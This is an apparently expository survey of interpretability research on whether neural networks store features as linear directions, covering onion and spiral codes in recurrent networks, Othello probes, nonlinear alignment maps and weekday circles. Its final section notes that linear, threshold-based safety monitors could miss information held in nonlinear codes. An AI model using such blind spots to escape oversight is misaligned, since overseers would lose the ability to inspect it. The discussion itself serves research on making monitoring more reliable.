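Recurrent networks can also use fewer dimensions by rotating the vectors they store. In *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs under Memory Demands*, Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) trained networks to repeat each input after a fixed delay. Each input had to stay in the state for several steps, so a two-dimensional state soon held more items than it had dimensions. Networks with purely linear updates shrank and rotated the whole state at every step, so old inputs spiraled into the origin.

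In that spiral, an item's direction depends on its age, and the network reads out the direction that matches the required delay. The items interfere with each other, but the network never has to remove one to read the next. The newest item is also the largest, which reverses the onion's order. Sharma and colleagues assume throughout that features are directions, so their results do not test the onion code, but they do show that a crowded recurrent state need not lead to one.

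### Why the onion intervention works on large networks

The onion intervention also succeeded 94% of the time in networks with 1,024 channels, although those networks have a separate subspace for every position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the intervention can approximate the gates of a large network. In all the networks, the gates start open and then close as the list goes on. The intervention's formula gives each channel its own rate of decay, and a mixture of fast and slow channels can approximate channels whose gates close sharply at different positions.

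In a simple case with two positions, two channels and g = 0, the formula can express separate subspaces exactly. Setting β = −1 and b = 2 gives the first channel a scale of 1 at the first position and 0 at the second. Setting β = 1 and b = −1 gives the second channel a scale of 0 at the first position and 1 at the second. Each position then has its own channel, so the code is not an onion representation.

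By itself, a high score for the onion intervention is weak evidence for an onion code. In 1,024-channel networks without feedback, the intervention succeeded 98% of the time even though swapping single-position subspaces worked every time. At 64 channels, it succeeded 41% of the time in networks without feedback and 87% of the time in those with feedback. The case for an onion code in small networks depends on both the success of the onion intervention and the failure of subspace swaps and one-shot probes.

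If channels decay at different rates, a symbol's direction can also change with position. Suppose a symbol's vector is (1, 1) and its two channels are multiplied by 0.5 and 0.1 at each position. The vector becomes (0.5, 0.1) and then (0.25, 0.01), so it shrinks and turns toward the first channel. The successful intervention allows for this turning, so it doesn't establish that size alone marks the position.

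### English words and a spiral

*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) later measured the turning directly in a network that repeats English words one phoneme, or speech sound, at a time. The network is a 128-unit LSTM, a recurrent network with gates like a GRU's but with two states, a hidden state and a memory cell. An earlier team had trained it on the 30,000 most frequent English words.

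Momeni and colleagues measured each phoneme's contribution by subtracting the network's state before the phoneme from its state after. The contributions got smaller from position to position, as the onion hypothesis predicts. They stayed the same size in three untrained networks of the same design, so the shrinking was learned. But the direction of a given phoneme's contribution also depended on its position. The directions were similar at neighboring positions and nearly perpendicular at distant ones.

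This led Momeni and colleagues to the spiral hypothesis, in which the scale decays with position and the network also rotates each phoneme's vector by an angle proportional to its position. For example, if a pair of coordinates turns by 10 degrees per position, a phoneme in fourth place has turned by 40 degrees. To compare the hypotheses, they edited the state to change one phoneme of a word and checked whether the network produced exactly the intended result. Some edits turned a real word into an invented one, and others did the reverse.

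| Intervention | Target is an invented word | Target is a real word |
|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 10% |
| A subspace for each pair of neighboring positions | 17% | 23% |
| Onion scaling | 63% | 90% |
| Spiral | 72% | 93% |

Single-position subspaces also failed in small GRUs, but this network is of a different kind and its lists follow the patterns of a real language. The spiral's advantage came mainly from the fourth position onward, where shrinking alone leaves the scales too close together to tell positions apart. The spiral formula has fewer trainable parameters than the onion formula, so extra flexibility doesn't explain its advantage.

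Other comparisons in the study weaken the case for exponential decay. With invented words as targets, a scale that changed linearly with position did as well as the full onion formula, at about 65% accuracy each. Learning an independent scaling vector for each position raised accuracy to 77%. The onion formula is therefore one of several useful but incomplete descriptions of this network. Some of the failures occur because many of the invented words contain sound sequences that English does not allow. When Momeni and colleagues excluded targets with three-phoneme sequences that never occur in the training words, the spiral's accuracy rose to 87%.

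The spiral lies between an onion and a set of separate directions. Neighboring positions largely share their directions and differ in magnitude, while distant positions barely share directions. Magnitude still matters, and no position has its own subspace that could be swapped, but this network does not fit the strict onion account, in which direction gives the symbol and magnitude alone gives its position. The study covers one trained network in one language, so directions may not turn with position in the GRUs that repeat random lists.

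### Limits of the code and of the evidence

An onion code gives access to a list only in order. A network has to identify and remove the first four symbols to reach the fifth, and a mistake in any layer corrupts the ones below it. Csordás and colleagues accept that the code suits memorizing a list and repeating it forward or backward. They also accept that it can't serve as a general memory in which the network can look up any item directly. They leave open whether it would be useful in more realistic tasks.

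The length of the list also depends on numerical precision. If each scale is 0.4 times the one before, as in the toy network, the ninth symbol has a scale of about 0.0007. In a 16-bit format where the numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, a layer that small would vanish when added to a number near 1, yet the GRUs learned the code easily in this format. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the networks get around the problem by spreading redundant copies over many channels, but they do not know how many items such a code can hold.

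In the repeat task, the onion code was the only solution the researchers found in networks with 48 and 64 channels. Results were mixed at 128 channels, where pair subspaces worked for about half of the interventions and a linear probe recovered 31% of the lists. At 256 channels and above, pair subspaces worked for nearly all interventions. The evidence for onion codes therefore comes from networks that are small for their task.

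The researchers tested only GRUs, because a GRU has a single state to edit while an LSTM has two. They expected other gated networks to learn similar codes, and the phoneme study partly supports this. They also think transformers and state-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, could learn onion codes, since large language models must also fit many features into limited space, but they did not test either. Two years later, Lee and colleagues' table of counterexamples still listed the onion code only for a GRU.

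## When a representation counts as nonlinear

Researchers have called the weekday circle, the number helix and the onion code "nonlinear". The three representations conflict with the view that features are one-dimensional and linear in different ways, and only the onion code lacks a linear subspace for the variable it stores. Even that conclusion depends on which variable researchers look for and which methods they allow. Earlier, a network trained on the board game Othello seemed to have a nonlinear code until researchers looked for a different variable.

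### Planes, curves and variables without a subspace

A feature that needs several dimensions, like the weekday, can still be linear, because it contributes a weighted sum of fixed directions to the hidden state.

The values of a feature may also lie on a curve within their subspace. In the number helix, a number maps nonlinearly to its sines and cosines, but a matrix multiplication then maps these coordinates to the hidden state. The curve still lies in a flat subspace, so it doesn't prevent swapping or steering the number.

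A curve limits which properties a single dot product can detect. In the plane of the month circle, a straight cut can separate only a run of neighboring months from the others, so a linear probe can pick out June to August but not the months with 31 days. To use whether a month has 31 days, a network has to store that property elsewhere or apply a nonlinear step.

In the onion code, no subspace holds only the second symbol of a list, so neither extra dimensions nor a curved set of values can explain the code.

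### How the Othello board became linear

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games, written as lists of moves. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, yet only 0.01% of the network's top predictions were illegal moves. When the researchers removed one of the four opening moves from the training games, the rate on ordinary games was still 0.02%, so memorization can't explain the network's success.

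The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% or more they got wrong on a network with random weights. A small nonlinear probe misclassified only 1.7%. When the researchers adjusted the hidden states until this probe predicted a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match. They concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

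Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network with different labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes for these labels were right on 91% of squares at the earliest point tested and up to 99.6% later, compared with 62 to 75% for probes using black and white labels. Always guessing the most common state of each square is right 62% of the time.

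The labels matter because a disc's color is a nonlinear function of two properties that the network can store linearly. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it does not, and let p be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black exactly when m × p = 1, so the black cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the white cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each color's two cases occupy opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates black from white, but a nonlinear probe can in effect multiply m and p.

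The labels "mine" and "yours" also suit the rules of the game because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, finding the legal moves requires knowing only which discs are one's own and which are the opponent's. In that paper, linear probes for these labels succeeded even on a one-layer network.

To check that the network uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the hidden states to flip a disc, and counted wrongly included and wrongly omitted moves. The network averaged 0.10 errors with this addition, 0.12 with the earlier nonlinear edit and 2.72 with no edit. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's.

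### Whether the onion code could dissolve too

Csordás and colleagues searched for subspaces for single positions and for pairs of neighboring positions. They may have missed a better choice of variable, just as Li and colleagues did.

One candidate comes from the toy code with scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Each symbol has one direction, and the strength along that direction is a decimal that encodes every position the symbol occupies. In the list b, a, a, the strength of b is 1 and the strength of a is 0.11. A 64-dimensional state has room for 30 independent symbol directions, so dot products could recover all 30 strengths exactly. Described this way, the onion code consists of ordinary one-dimensional features. The GRU's output step uses them in roughly this way, since it picks the symbol with the highest score.

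This change of variable achieves less than the one in Othello, where a researcher can change one square from "yours" to "mine" without changing the others. In the onion code, the strengths cannot be set independently, because each position holds exactly one symbol. For example, copying the strength of a from the list a, b, b into b, a, a gives both symbols a strength of 1, which no valid list does. Finding the second symbol also requires splitting each strength into its digits, which is nonlinear. The channels of the trained networks can also decay at different rates, so a symbol may not keep one direction at every position.

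No experiment can rule out every alternative variable. But the task requires the network to output the symbol at each position in turn, so anyone proposing an alternative would have to explain how the network extracts those symbols from the state.

### What unrestricted maps can fit

Researchers could also respond to a failed linear search by allowing nonlinear maps. Any reversible function could take the place of the rotation in distributed alignment search. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on this function, a perfect match exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

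- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one hidden state that would produce it.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for all of the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

An unrestricted function can behave like a lookup table. Swapping coordinates often creates a combination that no real input produces, and the function can map that combination to any hidden state, including one that yields the algorithm's answer. The match is then due to the function's flexibility and is not evidence of how the network works.

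The experiments showed that training can find such functions. In one task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. The match to a sensible algorithm fell sharply at the third layer with rotations, but was nearly perfect at every layer with nonlinear functions. The most flexible functions scored over 80% even on a network with random weights, where guessing would be right about half the time.

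In the second task, the model has to name the recipient in sentences where one of two people gives something to the other. The algorithm's single variable records the order of the names. Only the two largest of four Pythia language models learned the task, but nonlinear functions matched the algorithm perfectly to all four before any training. The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because they fail its last condition. With linear functions, the match in the largest model improved roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only after full training.

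Researchers who search only for linear maps assume the hypothesis they are testing, but if they allow any map, they can find an algorithm that the model doesn't implement.

Testing on new inputs partly solves this problem. The nonlinear functions for the sentence task did poorly on sentences with names absent from training. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that every network meeting the conditions implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm. They argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network does in new situations, and that an arbitrary map is unlikely to do so.

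The onion intervention is also a nonlinear map. Csordás and colleagues describe it as splitting the state into one symbol vector per position plus a remainder, replacing one symbol vector, and adding everything back up. But it has little of the flexibility that Sutter and colleagues exploited. At 64 channels, it has 2,176 trained parameters, 1,920 for the symbols and 256 for the scales. A rotation of the same state has 2,016 free parameters, so the onion search is about as flexible as the linear searches that failed.

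The intervention also adds the same vector for a given position and pair of symbols, whatever the rest of the list contains, so it cannot look up a suitable state for each list. It has to produce a whole list of up to nine symbols, whereas the maps in the other experiments only had to switch between two answers. These constraints make it hard to attribute the 87% success rate to overfitting. Overfitting is a greater concern for the probes that read the whole list, especially the GRU probe, which is itself a flexible network.

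### Storing features linearly and reading them linearly

A linear probe can fail even when a network stores its features as a plain sum. In Garg and colleagues' terms, such a network has linear representation but may lack linear accessibility.

The toy onion code is an example if we treat "a in second place" as a feature whose vector is 0.1 times the vector for a. The vectors for a in first, second and third place are parallel, so any vector that has a nonzero dot product with one also has a nonzero dot product with the others. The onion intervention changes a symbol by adding a vector that does not depend on the other symbols, and its success supports the additive part of this description for the trained networks.

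Storage and reading can also come apart without parallel vectors. If at most k of m features are active at once, about k² log m dimensions are enough for linear reading, compared with k log(m/k) for nonlinear reading. Garg and colleagues also proved that linear reading always requires at least on the order of

(k² / log k) log(m/k)

dimensions. Doubling the number of active features thus roughly quadruples the requirement for linear reading but only about doubles it for nonlinear reading.

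The construction behind the k² log m result keeps the error below ε by using directions of length one whose dot products with each other are below ε/k. Each of the at most k active features then adds less than ε/k of interference. Random directions with this property exist in about 4k² ln(m)/ε² dimensions. For a million features with ten active and an error below one half, this is about 22,000 dimensions, several times the width of Llama 3.1 8B. The expression for nonlinear reading, k log(m/k), is about 115, before an unspecified constant factor in the theorem.

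The lower limit holds even if each feature has different vectors for writing and reading. The proof uses the table of dot products between all reading and writing vectors. For accurate reading, the diagonal entries must be close to 1 and the others small, which requires many dimensions. With too few dimensions, at least one reading vector picks up interference from so many features that some k of them together push its result in the same direction by more than the permitted error.

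Adding an offset and a ReLU to each reading hardly improves the result, so a single neuron in the next layer has almost the same limit as a linear probe. The nonlinear reader in the theorem is much more powerful because it searches for the smallest total strength that reproduces the hidden state. Garg and colleagues leave open how much a two-layer network could read, and when dot products could read features that a network stores nonlinearly.

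A transformer usually has many layers after a given hidden state, so it could use features that no probe can read in one step. The GRU with an onion code uses such features over several time steps, with the help of its own output.

### Which changes of coordinates a claim must survive

The numbers in a hidden state depend on a choice of axes and units. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that researchers should state which changes of coordinates affect only how a representation is described. A claim about the representation must then hold under all of those changes. The paper compares three sets of changes, each narrower than the last.

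| Permitted changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Any reversible linear map, plus shifts | The dimension of a subspace and whether one subspace contains another |
| Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, plus shifts | Also angles and cosine similarities |
| Rotations and reflections, plus shifts | Also lengths and distances |

Stretching one axis of the weekday plane turns the circle into an ellipse. The days still lie in a plane and keep their order around the loop, but the angles between them are no longer equal. A reversible linear map can therefore change the exact angle between Monday and Tuesday, but not the fact that the weekday needs two dimensions. Yao and colleagues therefore treat the circle as compatible with linearity.

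Claims about length survive only the narrowest set of transformations. The strict version of the onion code survives more of them because it depends on ratios along a shared direction, not on the chosen units. A linear map A turns 0.1x into 0.1Ax, which changes the individual lengths but keeps a symbol in second place at a tenth of the size it would have in first place.

The network's architecture also determines which claims make sense. An attention head takes the dot product of two vectors, called the "query" and the "key". In ordinary attention, doubling all the queries and halving all the keys changes neither the dot products nor the model's output, so the length of a key is not a property of the function that the model computes. More general changes to the queries and keys cancel in the same way, so the angles between keys are not properties of that function either. None of these changes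 affects the hidden state that one layer passes to the next, so claims about the length of hidden states have a better basis.

### Magnitude codes in language models

Geiger and colleagues wrote that they knew of no pretrained large language model in which a nonlinear representation realizes a causal variable. A version of their paper that cites work from 2026 still includes this statement. They count the weekday circle as multidimensional but linear.

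An onion code can survive a transformer's normalization layers, which rescale each state to a standard length. The code depends on the relative sizes of the parts within a state, and rescaling preserves these. In the toy code, the lists b, a, a and b, a, b have the states (0.11, 1) and (0.10, 1.01). After rescaling, their directions still differ by 0.6 degrees, a small difference that later layers would have to detect.

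The length of a state can also matter indirectly, because each layer adds its output to the unrescaled state. Adding an output of length 5 at right angles to the state turns it by 14 degrees if the state has length 20, but by only 11 degrees if it has length 25.

In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) moved the hidden states in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia models by a fixed distance, either by changing their length or by turning them in a random direction. In the smaller model, whose states were typically 15 to 25 units long, turning them by a distance of 1 raised the prediction loss by 0.37, while changing their length by the same distance raised it by only 0.01.

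Subject-verb agreement showed the opposite pattern. At a distance of 5, changes in length reduced accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while changes in direction reduced it only to 87.9%. Restoring the original outputs of the normalization layers undid 30% of the extra loss from changes in length and 14% of the extra loss from changes in direction. The pattern differed in models with RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization that Llama and Mistral also use, so the result may not apply to the models in which researchers have studied weekday circles most closely.

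These experiments show that length affects what Pythia does, but not that length stores a variable. Changing the length of every state alters the balance between existing content and what each layer adds, which could disrupt grammar even if no grammatical property depends on length. To demonstrate a magnitude code, researchers would need to change the size of one component and show that this sets a particular property, such as making the subject plural, and that the verb changes to match. They would also need to show that no subspace swap has the same effect.

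Lee and colleagues list another possible counterexample, a "centroid affinity" representation of the token "an" in GPT-2 Large, but their table does not record whether an intervention confirmed it. They also list relations, such as the one between a company and its CEO, for which researchers found no linear representation in two language models. Neither entry shows that a model uses a nonlinear code for a causal variable.

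These findings therefore do not refute the statement by Geiger and colleagues, but that statement is weak evidence that language models have no such codes. Csordás and colleagues point out that most intervention methods can find only linear representations. A fairer search would use nonlinear maps that are as constrained as the onion intervention and test them on inputs they were not trained on.

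## Whether the findings refine the picture or show its units are wrong

Interpretability researchers largely agree that weekdays form a ring in several language models and that subspace swaps fail in small GRUs, but they disagree about what these findings mean for the linear representation hypothesis. Part of the disagreement is about words, because some researchers care most about how features combine and others about whether each feature is a single direction. The rest is about whether a plane, a curve or a set of separate points best describes the same data.

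### Adding and scaling

In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Chris Olah argued that the number of dimensions matters less than how features combine. He called a representation linear if the vector for two features together is the sum of their separate vectors ("composition as addition") and a feature gets stronger as its vector gets longer ("intensity as scaling").

A feature that fills a plane can meet both conditions. Each weekday has its own ray from the center of the ring, with the angle giving the day and the distance along the ray giving the strength. The cone-shaped weekday cluster in GPT-2 looks roughly like this. Olah expected existing methods to need little change if such features exist, but wrote that a representation that did not add and scale would send the field "back to the drawing board", reopening questions such as how to think about a network's weights. Most of the older evidence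 for linearity still holds under the new definition, because a probe or steering vector targets one fixed property, and that property still has its own ray in the plane.

The scaling condition rules out some ordinary features, though. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to find the direction from one US city to another, and it stored each city's map coordinates along two directions. Keeping only those two directions left the network 93% accurate, while removing them left it 22% accurate. Doubling a city's north–south coordinate describes a different place rather than a stronger version of the same fact, and doubling a cosine can give a number that is not the cosine of any angle. Prieto and colleagues concluded that such features may be an exception to mathematical linearity. But a dot product can still read a map coordinate, so this exception gives little reason to abandon the linear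 picture.

The onion code also keeps addition and breaks scaling. If a symbol's vector shrinks to a tenth of its length, the symbol moves to a later position in the list instead of becoming weaker. A dot product can recover the map coordinate but not the later symbols in the onion code. Olah considered requiring that a linear function approximately recover each feature's strength, but was unsure whether this belonged in the definition. For these two cases, that requirement separates the harmless exception, the map coordinate, from the serious one, the onion code, better than scaling does.

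Engels and colleagues first called their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, but changed the last word to "One-Dimensionally Linear" after interpretability researchers debated the meaning of "linear". They explain in a footnote that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and nonlinear only in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension. They call their proposal a "significant refinement" of the one-dimensional hypothesis, but they still claim that the plane is the unit and question whether single dictionary elements are the right things to study.

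### From many features to all of them

Smith, who distinguished the weak and strong forms of the hypothesis in 2024, accepted that networks store many things as directions. But researchers had mostly collected examples that fit this model, and however many they collected, those examples couldn't show that networks store everything as directions.

Smith's deeper reason for doubt was that a system can act on knowledge without storing it as a variable. A chess program may prefer one move to another because it has searched 200 moves ahead. The preference comes from the whole search, and the reason for it may not be stored in any single place in the program's memory. A list of features would then include the decision but not the reason. This would be a bigger problem for the hypothesis than a circular feature, because no line, plane or curve would represent the missing knowledge. Smith argued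 that this is possible but did not show that a language model works this way, and would have been surprised to find a literal tree search inside one.

Following Olah, Csordás and colleagues treated one-dimensionality as less important than the claim that features are directions. They presented the onion code, which they found in an actual network, as a counterexample to the strong form of the claim about directions. They also warned that researchers were "rapidly converging" on methods that can find only linear codes.

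The failure of these methods was obvious in the repeat task because a network that repeats a list must have stored it somehow. Researchers often don't know in advance what a language model has stored, so if a linear search finds nothing, they could wrongly conclude that the information isn't there.

Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that their network was small, but argue that its task was also simple, so a large network with a hard task might find nonlinear solutions too. Their results give this only limited support, because networks with 256 or more channels stored the same lists in linear subspaces.

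### The right direction or the right geometry

Steering along a straight line often makes a language model less fluent or changes behavior that the researcher did not mean to change. Wurgaft and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers have assumed the wrong geometry. They want to recast steering "from finding the right direction to finding the right geometry", which means choosing how to measure distance in activation space. In one of their proposals, the squared length of a small step dh from a state h is

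‖dh‖² / (α ρ(h) + β),

where ρ(h) describes how common natural states are near h, and α and β are positive constants. Steps through empty regions count as long, so the shortest path between two states tends to stay where natural states are common. If ρ is the same everywhere, the shortest path is a straight line, which makes ordinary steering a special case.

Their other tasks support the idea. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B between ages, its outputs strayed from normal by a total of 5.2 along the curve and 13.5 along the straight line. For letters of the alphabet, the totals were 2.4 and 7.0. They also trained a network to predict video frames of a car driving out of a valley. Steering its internal state along a straight line produced a blurred car that then jumped to its destination, while steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill. This is a fairer test of steering along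 a curve than the weekdays are, because the car can be at any position along the way.

The weekday result is harder to interpret. Wurgaft and colleagues consider it unnatural that straight-line steering jumps from one day to a distant one without passing through the days between. But a model with a separate direction for each day should do this too, because the straight path weakens one day while strengthening the other. The experiments in *Spokes, not a Ring* also suggest that few of Llama's states lie on the arcs between days. If so, a distance based on how common states are gives little reason to steer around the ring.

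A hidden state can still be described as a sum under these findings. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) describes it as a sparse sum of ordinary directions and points on curved shapes, all nearly at right angles to one another. It proposes distinguishing the two kinds of part by how the state can change. An ordinary feature's vector gets longer or shorter, so it changes along its own direction, while a point on a circle moves at right angles to its vector. This works for a circle of fixed radius, but in a cone like the GPT-2 weekday cluster, a point can also move outward along the radius, so the method would count that part as an ordinary direction.

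Fel, Kowal and Byun, in a post for Goodfire, describe block-sparse featurizers, which divide activations into multidimensional subspaces instead of single directions. They applied the method to vision models and report that most concepts in those models are multidimensional. Their opening example is a tree, which can vary in size, species and leaf color. But if two of these properties vary independently, they would be separate features under the definition by Engels and colleagues. A method based on subspaces will also tend to produce a description of the network in terms of subspaces, just as a sparse autoencoder produces one in terms of directions.

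### Two axes for a plane

The weekday circle can be written as a sum of any two perpendicular directions in its plane, each with its own strength, so the formula for the hidden state doesn't have to change. But the one-dimensional hypothesis also says that each direction stands for a property of the input, so this defense works only if both axes have a meaning of their own.

On an ideal ring with the first axis through Wednesday, the days have these coordinates:

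| | Sun | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First axis | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| Second axis | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 |

These axes can be named. The first runs from the weekend to midweek, and the second runs roughly from early in the week to late. A network might use the first axis alone, for example to predict whether an office is open, and for that purpose the axis would be an ordinary one-dimensional feature.

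The names are no help in moving from one day to the next. Monday and Friday have the same value on the first axis, but the day after Monday has the value 0.62 and the day after Friday has −0.90. The general rule is

new first coordinate = 0.62 × first − 0.78 × second,

so a network that steps around the ring needs both coordinates at once. Latitude and longitude are different, because moving north changes the latitude by the same amount at every longitude.

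The defense therefore preserves the notation of one-dimensional features, but whether the hypothesis holds depends on how the network uses the plane. A researcher could test this by changing only the first coordinate and checking whether predictions about weekends change while everything else about the day stays the same. Engels and colleagues moved the state to points across the plane, but recorded only the model's answers to calendar questions.

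### Seven features in one plane

A more serious rival to the two-dimensional reading is that the ring consists of seven one-dimensional features, one for each day. Neighboring directions are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart. Directions of length one at this angle have a dot product of cos 51.4° ≈ 0.62, which is far from perpendicular. But a network can still tell the days apart. If the text says Monday at strength 1, the dot products with the seven directions are

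- 1 for Monday
- 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday
- −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday
- −0.90 for Thursday and Friday.

A neuron that subtracts 0.7 and then applies a ReLU gives 0.3 for Monday and 0 for every other day. Seven such neurons recover the day exactly, as in the original account of superposition.

This readout works only for strengths between 0.70 and 1.12, because a weaker Monday falls below the threshold and a stronger one pushes Tuesday and Sunday above it. At strength 1, turning the state 6 degrees toward Tuesday activates both days. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair of neighboring days is about 44 degrees apart, so their overlap is 0.72 and a threshold of 0.7 would be too low to separate them. Choosing the day with the largest dot product avoids these problems.

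The readout also fails when two days are active together. Monday's vector plus Wednesday's is about 1.25 times Tuesday's, so the Tuesday neuron would respond most strongly, at 0.55, while the Monday and Wednesday neurons would each respond at only 0.08. Seven features can share a plane only if they are rarely active together, or if the days also differ in other dimensions.

The seven-feature reading and the two-dimensional reading predict the same seven points, so a plot can't be used to choose between them. The statistical definition of an irreducible feature doesn't help either, because it depends only on the cloud of points. The table lists observations that could distinguish the two readings.

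| Observation | Seven day features | One two-dimensional feature |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that mean something between two days | States stay lined up with one day or the other | States fall between the days, and predictions shift to match |
| How later layers use the plane | They read each day separately | They use the angle or the coordinates as numbers |
| More dimensions, or text in which the days are not correlated | The days spread out toward right angles | The plane remains, because a computation needs it |

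In Anthropic's update, Olah proposed a version of the first test. If a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would favor a single multidimensional feature. In Llama, clock times moved the state only slightly and no more than unrelated phrases did, which favors the seven-feature reading. It is less clear whether models use the angle, because the interventions by Engels and colleagues are consistent with both a network that does and one that reads each day separately, and Llama 3.1 8B does its adding on other circles. The only evidence for the last row of the table comes from small autoencoders, whose month circle disappeared when they had more room.

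However, separate points for the weekdays do not fully support one-dimensional features. Seven on-or-off features allow 128 combinations, but a weekday token normally activates only one feature, and a seven-feature description doesn't explain why. The ring could instead represent a single variable with seven possible values, which is neither a continuous angle nor a set of independent features.

### A theory of atoms

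In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend one-dimensional units with a testable version of the hypothesis. They assume that each state is a sum of at most K directions from a list of M, each with a strength of zero or more. They also require any combination of up to 2K directions to have a length well above zero, so that different sets of features never produce the same state.

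From these assumptions, they prove that if the inputs include a rich enough range of every combination of K features, no other list of the same size fits every state exactly with at most K elements at a time. Under the same condition, a shorter list must use at least twice as many elements on some inputs.

If the directions for the seven days lie exactly in a plane, they violate the requirement about lengths, because Monday plus Wednesday minus about 1.25 times Tuesday is the zero vector. The days therefore cannot all be atoms if K is 2 or more. The theory can include them only if their directions also differ enough outside the plane. The proof of uniqueness also requires texts in which features combine freely, and weekdays rarely combine at a single token.

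The theory predicts that even a small dictionary will recover the most common true features rather than blends of them. A single element for "tree beside a sidewalk" could save space, but the dictionary would then need a correction for every tree without a sidewalk. Peng and colleagues tested this with sparse autoencoders of 512 to 131,072 elements, trained on two models that turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the elements in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their elements, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

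These results count against the most serious objection to the hypothesis, that dictionaries never settle on a common list because there are no separable units. They are weaker evidence that the units are one-dimensional, because the elements that each covered part of Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-count curve also had similar ranges in dictionaries of different sizes, even though together they described a single curve.

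### Stating the hypothesis so that it could fail

In their September 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues complain that researchers rarely state the hypothesis in a form that evidence could refute. They call unfalsifiable claims "not even wrong", a phrase borrowed from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli.

Inconsistent names add to the confusion. Smith's weak form is the claim that some features are directions, but *How to track your tangent space* uses the same name for the claim that states are sums of lines and curved shapes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false", but defines it as the claim that all features are linear, universal, scalable and disentangled directions, so a feature that lacked any one of these properties would refute it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for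 AI safety, calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. This is reasonable, but it can't be tested until someone specifies those settings.

Lee and colleagues also explain why success in one case is little evidence of success in the next. One study of gender may test whether a direction turns "king" into "queen", while another looks for gender bias in sentences about nurses, so the two may not concern the same feature. New models keep replacing the ones researchers have tested. The proofs that training favors linear structure cover only a model's final layer, but researchers usually find the clearest linear features in the middle layers.

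Their proposed statement therefore concerns one feature in one setting, and it sets a tolerance ε in advance. The feature is linearly represented if there are weights W and an offset b for which the average error satisfies

E[ℓ(Wx + b, y)] ≤ ε,

where x is the hidden state, y is the correct value of the feature and ℓ measures the error.

This definition classifies the standard counterexamples differently. On an ideal weekday ring, if W has one row for each of the seven days, picking the day with the highest score gives zero error. The weekday is therefore linearly represented, even though Lee and colleagues list the circle as a counterexample elsewhere in the survey. In the toy onion code, the best linear readout of the second symbol is wrong on two of the eight lists, so the feature fails for any tolerance below 25%. The proposal makes the hypothesis testable, but a feature can pass without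 being one-dimensional because the test only checks whether a weighted sum can read it.

If the hypothesis failed a test for a particular model, layer and feature, theorems that assume it would no longer apply there. Results from linear probes or sparse autoencoders would still be valid observations, but researchers could no longer use the hypothesis to justify choosing those methods, and a nonlinear method might have found more.

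### Monitors, catalogs and safety

Csordás and colleagues connect their warning to AI safety. Researchers who want to certify a model as safe, or to catch an unsafe mechanism before it does harm, need to find mechanisms whatever form they take. Engels and colleagues have the more distant goal of turning the circuits of more capable models into programs that researchers can formally verify. That would require the variables the model uses, and a dictionary that splits one variable into pieces would give the wrong variables.

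The risk depends on the kind of code. A monitor that compares one dot product with a threshold can detect a single day on a ring, as the calculation above shows. It would miss much of what an onion code stores, because it can't read the later layers reliably. A nonlinear monitor could read more, but with no limits on its form it could also find patterns that the model never uses. The onion experiments used lists of random symbols, so they show how a monitor could fail but aren't evidence that one has missed anything dangerous.

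Smith was concerned about plans to list all of a model's features and check that each is safe. Finding one direction for something worrying is enough to show that a model represents it, and the weak form of the hypothesis allows for that. Declaring a model safe because nothing on the list looks dangerous requires the strong form, as well as features that people can interpret.

It also requires a complete list, which may be unattainable even if every feature is a direction. Olah noted in Anthropic's update that a dictionary of 13 million features included some neighborhoods of San Francisco, while Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah estimated that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found, and suggested that the rarest might be effectively impossible to detect.
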